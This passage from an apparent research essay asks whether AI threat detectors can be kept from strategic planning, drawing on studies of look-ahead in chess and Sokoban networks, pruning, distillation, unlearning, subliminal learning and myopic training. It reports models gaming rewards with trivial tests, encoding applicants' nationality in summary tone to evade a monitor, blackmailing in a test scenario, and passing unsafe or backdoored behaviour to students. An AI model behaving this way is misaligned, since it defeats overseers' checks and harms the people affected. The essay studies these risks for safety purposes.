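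An ordinary search program would never miss a checkmate in one move. Leela does look ahead, but inconsistently, and its other habits can override what it finds. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about training a planner by accident, but it also makes the ability harder to remove. If Leela evaluates each candidate move largely through features specific to that move, there may be no planning module to delete.

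### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Leela learned from the results of search, so it could have learned to look ahead by imitating it. The network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* had no planner to imitate and learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

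The researchers trained probes to read from the network, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These directions, drawn as arrows, show the network's planned routes. The network built several routes at a time, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a direct route turned out to be blocked, it replaced that route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

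To test how reliably overwriting these maps would redirect the network, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. While the network played, they added activity that meant "never go here" along the short route and activity that pointed towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels, and the box took it in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Random changes of about the same size produced the long route 28% to 34% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% for boxes.

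The researchers also saved copies of the network during early training. Copies with more accurate internal plans tended to gain more from extra time to think, which suggests that the plans and the benefit of thinking developed together. Rewarding the network for finishing puzzles was enough to produce planning, without anyone deciding to build a planner into it.

Sokoban and chess are close to the worst case for avoiding planning, because looking ahead helps at nearly every step. It doesn't help a network sort DNA sequences by whether they encode toxins or harmless proteins, so there is little reason to expect look-ahead in such a network. A detector that learns to predict an intruder's next ten actions is more like Leela. Researchers could check whether such a detector looks ahead by training one on staged intrusions and applying the same three tests, with the intruder's later steps in place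 of the third move.

### What a chess network cannot plan

A network that plans within its task may still be harmless outside it. Ruoss and colleagues' network takes only a fixed-length description of a chessboard and a possible move, and outputs only an estimate of the chance of winning, so nobody can ask it how to deceive an auditor. The parts that Leela uses to look ahead are just as specialised, since several of them are based on how knights, bishops and rooks move.

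Changing the rules of the game can weaken such a network. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network to choose Stockfish's preferred move, then tested it on unfamiliar chess variants. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, its Lichess rating was 1,571, about the same as its 1,550 in ordinary chess. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, its rating fell to 1,178.

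The Chess960 result makes the network look better than it is, because people also lose the benefit of memorised openings. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, which run a new search in every position, the network came third of six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde it came last, against a version of Stockfish that supports the variant.

On boards with up to 15 white knights, the network still made legal moves 90.2% of the time but found Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of positions, so its grasp of the rules transferred better than its strategy. If its skill at chess transfers this poorly to a board with extra knights, it is unlikely to transfer to tasks outside chess, such as planning a burglary.

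Fine-tuning can't easily remove this limit. Making a chess network plan a cyberattack would require replacing its inputs and outputs and teaching it about computers, which amounts to training a new network. A little of the old network might be reusable, but an attacker would do better to start with a general model. Filtering and unlearning provide weaker protection because they leave a language model with most of the knowledge that a plan needs.

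### How broad would a detector's training be?

How well training from scratch on one narrow task protects against strategic planning depends on how much of the world the network can represent. A DNA screener only classifies sequences written in a four-letter alphabet, so even if it learned to look ahead, it would have nothing but DNA to plan about.

Network traffic is a wider subject. A detector trained on it would represent accounts, machines and permissions, and if it learned to predict intrusions, it might represent the intruder's next steps. It could then plan within a computer network, which is where it would run. It would still have no information about the engineers who answer its alerts or the company that owns the servers, unless the logs contained their messages.

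A secret weapons project leaves traces in purchase orders, shipping records, job advertisements, satellite images and scientific papers in several languages. To spot what is odd in these traces and recognise cover stories, a detector has to learn how ordinary companies and laboratories behave and something about why people lie. Its training data would therefore look much like the data for a general language model. Such models already learn some look-ahead from predicting text, as the experiments on rhymes and occupations suggest.

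Developers could narrow the training data by leaving out prose and using only tables of transactions. They would lose any evidence in people's writing, but the detector would have much less material from which to learn about persuasion and deceit. They could also train a separate detector for each kind of evidence. Each would be nearly harmless alone, but a person or another system would then have to combine the results.

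Limiting a model's output to scores helps less than it seems to, because another program can use the scores to choose actions. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues can only score moves, but with a program that picks the highest-scoring move, it plays at grandmaster level. Similarly, a detector might return only a suspicion score for a series of actions. A scaffold could generate thousands of possible schemes, score them all with the detector and keep the least suspicious. An attacker who stole the detector could do this without any fine-tuning.

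### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Narrow networks can beat general ones. The smallest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues compared, with only 9 million weights, reached a rating of 2,054 against programs on Lichess and solved 88.9% of the puzzles. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, had a rating of 1,755 and solved 66.5%. That model is now old, and chess suits specialists unusually well because an engine can label as many positions as anyone wants. There is no equivalent way to label billions of purchase records with the buyers' true intentions.

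Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best system in a given domain is usually fairly good at everything, and that most specialised models are general models with some fine-tuning. One of their examples is a language model for computer security built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Such a model may look narrow to its users, but it probably retains any planning it learned during broad pretraining.

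Michaud and colleagues tested one possible reason broad training helps. They gave small networks strings of 64 random bits, with four hidden groups of four bits. Each simple task was to determine whether one group contained an odd or even number of 1s. The combined task was to do the same for all 16 bits in the four groups. Separate control bits indicated which task to do.

The combined task is very hard to learn directly, because changing any one of the 16 bits reverses the answer. A network that has identified 15 of them still does no better than guessing, so partial progress produces almost no training signal.

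When the researchers trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they mixed in the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, most of them within 200 million examples. A network probably learns first whether each group is odd or even, and then only has to combine four answers. The successful networks had two hidden layers, which fits this explanation. With only one, 19 of 40 succeeded, and they took much longer.

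If detection works like this, a detector trained only on finished schemes might never learn to recognise them. It might first need to learn simpler things, such as how a purchasing department works, what a false invoice looks like, and what people do when they expect an inspection. The last of these is already a large part of planning.

But "broad" training in this experiment meant adding four tasks to the original one, and all four were parts of it. The experiment gives no evidence that a network must train on unrelated text to detect fraud. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a large body of text. The lesson for developers is to look for the components of a detection skill and teach those, instead of choosing between one task and the entire web. It is unknown whether they could leave out every component that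 also serves planning.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If broad training is necessary, developers could train a general model and then cut it down. They could do this by pruning, which deletes the parts of the network that matter least for the chosen task, or by distillation.

Michaud and colleagues pruned networks that had learned two unrelated families of bit-counting tasks. They deleted the neurons that contributed least to one family, then trained the remaining network a little more. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the skill they wanted to keep, they could often still recover some of the other family's skill. The two skills shared neurons, to a degree that varied with each network's random starting weights.

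Extra training on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed the weights of entire neurons towards zero, was more successful. In the one network described, the unwanted skill then did not come back at any level of pruning. The result is promising for removing an ability, but it came from two unrelated families of tasks, and detecting a scheme has a great deal in common with devising one.

Skills seem to be more spread out in a real language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise in Python code. After some further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. They found no sign of separate Python neurons that a developer could keep while deleting the rest. They also did not test what else the pruned model could still do, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pruning a model this way removes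 its other skills or only makes it smaller.

If a general model already existed, pruning it still took less data than training a specialist of the same size from scratch to the same performance. Companies that want a detector will usually have access to a general model, so the cheaper choice is to start from one, even though it may already be able to plan. A developer who wanted to avoid starting from such a model would have to spend more or accept a weaker detector.

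How much weaker a narrow system is than a general one may depend on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model might be a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, in which case developers should be able to transfer the few that a detector needs. Or its ability might come mostly from a single general algorithm, in which case a narrow system may never match it. Leela, with its knight heads and its separate machinery for checkmates, looks more like a collection. But Leela only plays chess. For a network that had to model laboratories, shipping companies and liars, one general way of looking ahead might be more efficient than thousands of specialized ones.

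## Does distilling a model into a specialist leave planning behind?

Distillation can leave an ability behind, but planning would be hard to leave behind this way. The method works best when the student starts from random weights and the teacher's outputs show no trace of the unwanted ability. A student trained only on yes-or-no verdicts could come close to meeting both conditions, but it would probably be poor at detecting new kinds of threat. Training it on the teacher's written reasoning would help it detect more of them, but it would probably also learn to plan.

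### What the student imitates

Suppose the teacher, a strong general model, labels a million case files as suspicious or harmless. It may have chosen some labels by working out what a smuggler would do next, but the student model is trained only on the files and the labels. Developers hope the student will learn to reproduce the labels by simpler means.

Students often get more than the teacher's final answer. They train to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer, or to every possible next token if the teacher is a language model. The usual imitation loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of mismatch that maximum-entropy unlearning uses:

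KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for answer v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The loss is large when q(v) is low for an answer where p(v) is high. If the teacher gives theft 90% and a routine backup 10%, a student that gives each of them 50% has a loss of 0.37, and a student that gives theft 10% and the backup 90% has a loss of 1.76.

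This formula uses only the outputs, so it doesn't reward a student for copying the teacher's method, but the student can still find a similar method by itself. The chess network that imitated Stockfish's estimates may have learned some look-ahead in this way.

### Two students with the same outputs

The student's starting weights matter a great deal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. The oracle behaves as the bilingual model would after perfectly unlearning Korean.

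They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. By the end, both students' outputs were almost identical to the oracle's.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and used the result from whichever worked best for the attacker. The student that had once been bilingual recovered its Korean quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with models of 300 million weights, where the original could do all four arithmetic operations and the oracle could only add and subtract.

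Developers usually make a specialist by fine-tuning a pretrained model, which produces the first kind of student. Its verdicts might show no sign of planning, but it would probably still be able to plan.

Starting from random weights doesn't make an ability hard to learn, either. In the comments on the paper's accompanying post, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers mentions that even the oracle reached 50% on multiplication and division under their attack. The student had to learn simple arithmetic from scratch, but this took only about 2 million tokens.

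### Unlearning first, then distilling

An oracle for planning would be a capable model that had never learned to plan. Nobody has one, so Lee and colleagues tested a substitute they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They applied one of three unlearning methods (gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU) to the original model, then trained a student with random weights to imitate the result. The post compares this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, so that the pupils don't learn any, however much the teacher knows.

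With all three unlearning methods, and for both Korean and arithmetic, the student resisted relearning better than the unlearned teacher did. Some students resisted it nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. How closely the teacher behaves like a model that never learned the skill seems to matter. Maximum entropy cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3% and left addition and subtraction at 80%. RMU left multiplication and division at 6.8% and addition and subtraction at 62%, and its student was noticeably easier to retrain.

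Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They call this UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student starts from

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. If α is 0, the student is simply the unlearned model. If α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights. At α = 0.6, every weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. The student then imitates the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the skills to keep, or until it has gone through the training data once.

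More damage made relearning slower, but the repair then took more computing power. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The settings that use less computing power are less impressive. One commenter on the post noted that getting half the robustness of filtering takes about 30% of the computing power of retraining, and had hoped to get nearly all of that robustness with 1%. But a company that already plans to distil a model could add the unlearning step with little extra computing power.

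The most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and the hazardous biology and hacking questions in WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning of both subjects, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues used a mild setting, α = 0.25, because they were limited to 300 million tokens for the repair, or 0.015% of what Google had used for training. When they tried α = 0.6, the MMLU score never rose above 25%, the score expected from guessing.

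They expect a large developer to do much better with more data. That is plausible, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a replication or a test on a larger model.

The best reason to try Unlearn-and-Distill on planning is that it needs few labels. Unlike a filter, it only needs a teacher that has stopped showing the ability. Lead author Bruce Lee writes in the personal essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that he suspects no method that uses little compute will ever remove an ability robustly, because each of a network's weights supports many behaviours, and that some large part of the network has to be rebuilt.

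### When the teacher gives itself away

The post also describes a failed attempt to remove a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees. The researchers unlearned the ability and distilled the resulting model into a fresh student, but the student relearned it easily, which a model trained on filtered data would not have done. This may be because the teacher's probabilities reflect how easily a story about a garden can include a tree, whereas Korean and English rarely appear in the same sentence.

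In a preliminary experiment, the team skipped unlearning and only removed the unwanted examples from the text used to train the student to imitate the teacher. This worked when the unwanted skill was Korean, but when wanted and unwanted text had similar contexts, the student learned the unwanted skill anyway.

The researchers give the example of a company with two data centres, one of them secret. A developer deletes every sentence about the secret site and keeps one that gives the other site's location. At the place name in that sentence, the teacher assigns high probability to both locations, so the student learns about both.

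Distillation seems likely to pass on some planning, even through ordinary text. After "The company moved its money abroad before", a teacher that plans will give some probability to "the", "it", "announcing" and "regulators", and these probabilities reflect its sense of why people do things in a certain order. A student that matches all of them over billions of tokens might pick up a good deal of that sense. One researcher makes a similar argument about deception, which requires a model to work out what is true, what others believe and how to change those beliefs. He expects this ability to be spread through the weights and hard to separate from benign ones.

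The commenter who criticised how much compute UNDO needs also doubted that Unlearn-and-Distill differs much from filtering. He argued that an RMU model roughly produces noise when a text looks harmful and behaves normally otherwise, so distilling it is like using it to filter the data. The researchers replied that small differences in the probabilities on harmless text could matter, but neither side had tested this. If the commenter is right, the method will struggle with planning for the same reason a filter does.

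### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger way for a teacher model to pass on a trait unintentionally, which they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then removed any explicit reference to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on what was left. The student often acquired the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes a student of a cat-loving teacher answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

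The original theory requires the student to start close to the teacher, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains. Suppose the two begin with the same weights, and fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

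d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

This is never negative. Imitation therefore tends to pull the student towards everything that fine-tuning changed in the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because each then has a different J.

In his essay, Lee makes an optimistic guess based on this condition. If a model only pretends to share people's goals, a student with different starting weights might learn the pretence without the hidden goals, because hidden traits would not pass to it.

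That guess now looks less safe, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When students learned from numbers sampled from the teacher, the effect was much weaker if the two did not share a base model. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared a base model with their teacher developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

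These students had all been pretrained, unlike Lee and colleagues' fresh students. Tang and colleagues also tried students from early in pretraining. In the experiments with probabilities, a student that had trained for only 2,000 steps picked up almost no preference, and the ability to do so appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A student with random weights may therefore be unable to pick up a preference at first but become able to as it learns.

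In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mostly learns a single vector, which shifts its activity in the same direction as the teacher's. When they could not make a model prefer an animal by adding a vector, as with raccoons and giraffes, the student did not pick up the teacher's preference for that animal either. Planning, unlike a preference for an animal, is a computation with many steps, so a single vector probably can't carry it. But a vector can shift Qwen3's preference between sooner and later rewards, so a student that could already plan might inherit its teacher's preference for later rewards.

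A student model can also pick up its teacher's habits of action. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on filtered records of an unsafe agent's work showed 34.3 percentage points more unsafe behaviour in one setting, and 20 points more than a control in another. The students became more destructive when their instructions were ambiguous, but they still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. The results varied a lot between training runs.

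### Replacing the teacher's answers

If some of a teacher's answers show planning, a developer might leave them out of the student's training data. Google DeepMind's June 2026 post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) suggests that this won't be enough.

The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open family of models, and varied which model's answers it learned from. When the answers came from the related model Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash picked up two of that model's behaviors: expressing doubt that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviors largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's own training data, which other models had written.

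The team then picked out the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the student's confusion about the date went away. When they deleted the same prompts, almost nothing changed. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Google DeepMind counts this as evidence against subliminal learning because the two Gemini models started from different weights, but Tang and colleagues' results have since weakened that inference. Blackmail, at least, also has a more ordinary explanation. Gemini tends to role-play, a student model can learn this tendency from many kinds of answers, and a model that role-plays will sometimes play a blackmailer.

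For a detector, this suggests replacing the teacher's answers wherever it plans, so that the student sees another way to handle the same case. A second teacher that can handle these cases without planning is hard to find. Human analysts could write some of the answers, but they plan too, so they would have to leave out their forecasts.

### Three students of one detector

No published experiment seems to compare how much planning different kinds of student model inherit from a teacher that detects threats, so what follows is partly guesswork. Suppose the teacher looks for secret data centres. One file shows a furniture importer has bought 400 graphics cards, rented a warehouse with an unusually large power supply and cancelled its next three shipments of chairs. The teacher reasons that anyone building a data centre there would soon need cooling equipment and probably order it through another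 company. It finds a second firm at the same address and marks the file as suspicious.

The first student gets only the teacher's verdicts. If the teacher flags one file in 1,000, a million verdicts contain about 11,400 bits of information, or 1.4 kilobytes, which is less than a page of text. This is far too little to copy a sophisticated planner. The student could still learn to plan on its own if that were the easiest way to match the verdicts, as the Sokoban network did when it was trained only with a reward for solving puzzles. More probably, it would learn simple patterns, such as that furniture importers don't normally buy graphics cards.

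That shortcut would fail if a secret project bought its chips through a games company. The first student would also have trouble reading the files, because a network with random weights can't learn to understand invoices and emails from 1.4 kilobytes. Developers could give it tables of transactions instead, or start from a pretrained language model and accept whatever planning it already has.

The second student gets the teacher's probabilities, which might be an 83% chance that this file is suspicious, but only 41% if the warehouse had an ordinary power supply. Across thousands of similar files, such differences show which details affect the teacher's estimates.

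Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) show in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* that a teacher's probabilities can pass on memorised labels that the student never trained on. They had a small network, the teacher, memorise random labels from three classes for a set of points. Students trained on the plain labels of 60% of the points got about 30% of the rest right, no better than guessing. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same 60% got about 50% of the rest right, although the labels followed no rule they could have learned.

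A student trained on its teacher's probabilities can also pick up behaviour that the teacher shows only in special circumstances. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers to ordinary prompts refused at most 3% of requests with the trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on the same kind of prompt refused between 19% and 85.5%, although none of them had seen an example of the triggered behaviour. A teacher's planning might likewise not show in its verdicts on easy files but still affect its probabilities.

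Developers could reduce this risk by passing on only one probability per file, instead of one for every possible next word. In the trigger experiment and most of the other experiments with probabilities, students matched the teacher over its whole vocabulary, which gives them much more information.

On new threats, the second student would probably beat the first, but it might also inherit the teacher's blind spots. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small transformer on modular addition, a kind of clock arithmetic, and stopped before it had moved from memorising answers to finding the rule. Students that matched its smoothed-out probabilities failed on new sums too, even after training five times as long. Some students trained on probabilities sharpened until they were almost plain labels did find the rule.

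The third student gets the teacher's written reasoning, including the remark about cooling equipment and the second company. Companies already pass on general reasoning this way, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on reasoning written by its R1 model. This student would probably be the best of the three at detecting a new kind of scheme, because it would have practised asking what a person with a given goal needs next and how that person would try to hide it. The same practice would teach it most of what strategic planning requires, since changing "they would order it through another company" to "I would" turns the detector's explanation into a plan.

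A compromise would be to train the student on a verdict and a list of evidence, such as "two firms share an address", with no forecast of what anyone will do. The student should learn less planning than it would from the teacher's full reasoning, and handle new threats better than it would if trained on verdicts alone. This would work best if the analysts or models writing the lists had not seen the teacher's reasoning, because its forecasts could still influence which evidence they chose and how they ordered it.

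Researchers could test part of this on Sokoban with little compute. They could use the network that plans its routes, or an ordinary solver, to label thousands of half-finished puzzles as solvable or not. They would then train new student networks on the yes-or-no labels, the probabilities or written solutions, and use probes to see which students had learned to represent future moves. They should also test the students on unfamiliar layouts, because a student that had learned only common dead ends might do well only on familiar ones.

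Whichever student developers chose, they would need to keep the teacher, because new schemes would require new verdicts and the student would be out of date until someone retrained it on them. Even if the student monitoring the world could not plan, a teacher that could plan would still determine what the student learned to detect.

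## Do short-sighted training objectives prevent long-range planning?

Short-sighted training removes one incentive for a system to plan, but not its ability to do so. If each step earns only its immediate reward, the system gains nothing by acting to increase later rewards. It may still have to think far ahead to get the current step right, and a large pretrained model can already do some of this. Scoring a detector separately on each verdict should still remove most of its incentive to manipulate future cases, as long as its verdicts don't affect its later training data.

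### One point now or three points later

Suppose a detector notices an intruder's first move on a company network. Action A is to report it immediately, which earns 1 point and closes the case. Action B is to report nothing, which earns no points today but lets the intruder get further in, so the detector can report a much bigger attack tomorrow and earn 3 points.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action:

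r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so training favours B. Myopic training sets γ to zero, which removes every later reward from the sum. A is still worth 1 but B is now worth 0, so training favours A.

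In this case the short-sighted detector behaves better. But the security team might have good reason to watch an intruder for a day, for example to find out who else is involved. A detector trained with γ = 0 on these rewards would never learn to wait, however useful waiting was.

### An overseer who supplies the foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to restore some of that preference for later benefits. In this method, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an overseer looks at each action and awards extra points for how useful it seems likely to be later. Training then maximises the immediate reward plus the approval, for the current step only. If the security team gives B an approval of 2 and A none, B scores 2 and A scores 1, so training favours B again.

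Ordinary training would teach the detector to wait because waiting had led to more reward, whether or not anyone understood why, whereas MONA teaches it to wait only if the overseer can see beforehand why waiting would help.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps that together earn a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten test cases for it and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned points for tests that were valid and correct, and then for the share of them its program passed. The scoring didn't check whether the tests covered the problem well.

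The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its score went up, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote better programs. Both models could earn the same points at each step, but MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the points the program earned afterwards.

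The setup of the second experiment is closer to that of a detector that writes reports. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time.

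The ordinary model soon scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalised it, because the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary was favourable, citing a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with the same finances, it was unfavourable, on the grounds that hardly any disposable income was left. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's did not change.

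It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still signalled nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third setting was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earned a point, and the game ended when the camera detected it. An agent that planned far enough ahead could block the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. The fully myopic agent never learned to do this, but the behavior became more common as the researchers let training account for more future steps. However, the researchers calculated the approval from an agent that already behaved as intended, which made it unusually good. With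 noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

These results are good evidence that the training signal matters, but the language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the one longer task was a toy problem. The results don't show how MONA would work on a task with hundreds of steps.

### Where approval fails

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed decision-making model and based the approval on the quality of its decision. The trained model again encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model detected it. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the signal without knowing why the prediction was high.

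MONA also can't stop a bad action that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that simply listed the expected answers. So the overseer has to keep each step small enough to check, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable. The system can also still benefit from making its current action look better than it is.

MONA probably also reduces performance. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would hardly have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

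The more basic difficulty is that MONA isn't meant to produce a guardian that cannot plan. Its approval trains the model to take steps because they will be useful later, a form of planning that people can follow. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent may know how to carry out an undetectable hack and still have no reason to do it. This claim concerns the agent's incentives, not its abilities. They also say that a plain myopic agent, with no approval, is sometimes enough, which might be true for labelling files as suspicious or harmless.

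### Why short-sighted training can produce far-sighted thinking

Leela Chess Zero was trained on one position at a time, but it probably learned to look ahead because the best move depends on how the opponent will answer it. Detecting intruders can also require looking ahead, since whether Monday's login is suspicious may depend on what an intruder could do with it on Tuesday. Even if training rewards a detector only for the right verdict on Monday, myopic cognition would make it worse at reaching that verdict.

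Another difficulty is that a pretrained language model may already be able to plan, and not rewarding planning is different from penalising it. If a developer fine-tunes such a model with γ = 0 on single verdicts, training will strengthen planning that helps with the verdict and barely change the weights behind planning that makes no difference to it, so the ability is likely to survive. Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper over existing abilities suggests the same.

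### Cutting the link to later words

A more direct approach is to change what each part of the model's computation learns from. A language model stores the results of its computation at each token and can use them to predict later tokens. Ordinary training therefore adjusts the computation at each token both to predict the next token and to produce information that helps predict later ones.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed the training incentive to prepare for later tokens. In their version of myopic training, the model can still use stored results from earlier tokens to predict later ones, but errors in those later predictions no longer change the computation that produced the results. They call the difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one the myopia gap. It measures how much the ordinary model gains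 by preparing for later tokens in ways that make its prediction of the current token worse. If the gap is small, information that helps later is mostly a by-product of predicting the next token. They call such by-products breadcrumbs.

They first built an artificial task in which preparation was essential. A small model read a series of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a rapidly varying function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. The easy way is to compute the function for each number as it arrives and store the result. The ordinary model learned to do this and had an error of 0.003 in one version of the task. The myopic model's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero.

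English required much less preparation. With GPT-2's architecture and 124 million weights, the loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. These losses are roughly equivalent to choosing among 27 and 30 equally likely tokens, respectively. A model that could not read the stored results from earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, equivalent to about 206 choices. Most of the help that GPT-2 gets from earlier tokens therefore seems to come from breadcrumbs.

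Wu and colleagues gave models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, some further training, both myopic and ordinary. From 70 million weights upwards, myopic training hurt performance more in larger models. Part of this gap may exist because the models had already had ordinary training and did not fully adjust to the myopic kind. The AI company Conjecture informally trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights both ways and also found that the gap grew with size, but it published no figures.

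When Wu and colleagues padded the numbers in multiplication problems with extra zeros, the ordinary model got more answers right, apparently because it used the time spent on the zeros to work on the problem, but the myopic model did worse. A detector trained like the myopic model might therefore be less able to work on a hidden calculation while it writes something unrelated, which would make it somewhat easier to supervise.

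A model trained with a short-sighted objective could still look ahead when this helped with the current token, as when it chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming. It could also write a plan down in words and read it back. A developer who used this method on a superhuman detector would remove only one kind of look-ahead, and would lose more performance the larger the model was.

### How far ahead language models look

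Next-word prediction is already a short-sighted objective in one respect, because the training text is fixed and a model can't improve its score by steering the text towards something easier to predict. Models learn to look ahead anyway, which gives some idea of how much planning can develop without any reward for influencing the future.

Planning seems to be widespread and shallow in language models. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights on rhyming couplets. The researchers measured how a model's internal activity at the end of a line differed between two rhymes, then added that difference at a single token. After a first line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma 2 normally wrote a second line ending in "sing". When they added the difference for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

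The vector changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. A changed rhyme alone might not show planning, because adding the vector at the last word of the first line might only change the model's representation of the sound it has to match. To check whether the middle of a line led up to its ending, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word and had the models complete what was left. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

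Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning and found much less of it in couplets. When they steered the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the words of the original line did. In most cases, the model seems to have started a line with little information about how it would end, and to have retrieved the sound it needed from the earlier text only after detecting that the end was near. In a few couplets, the largest model they examined this way did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

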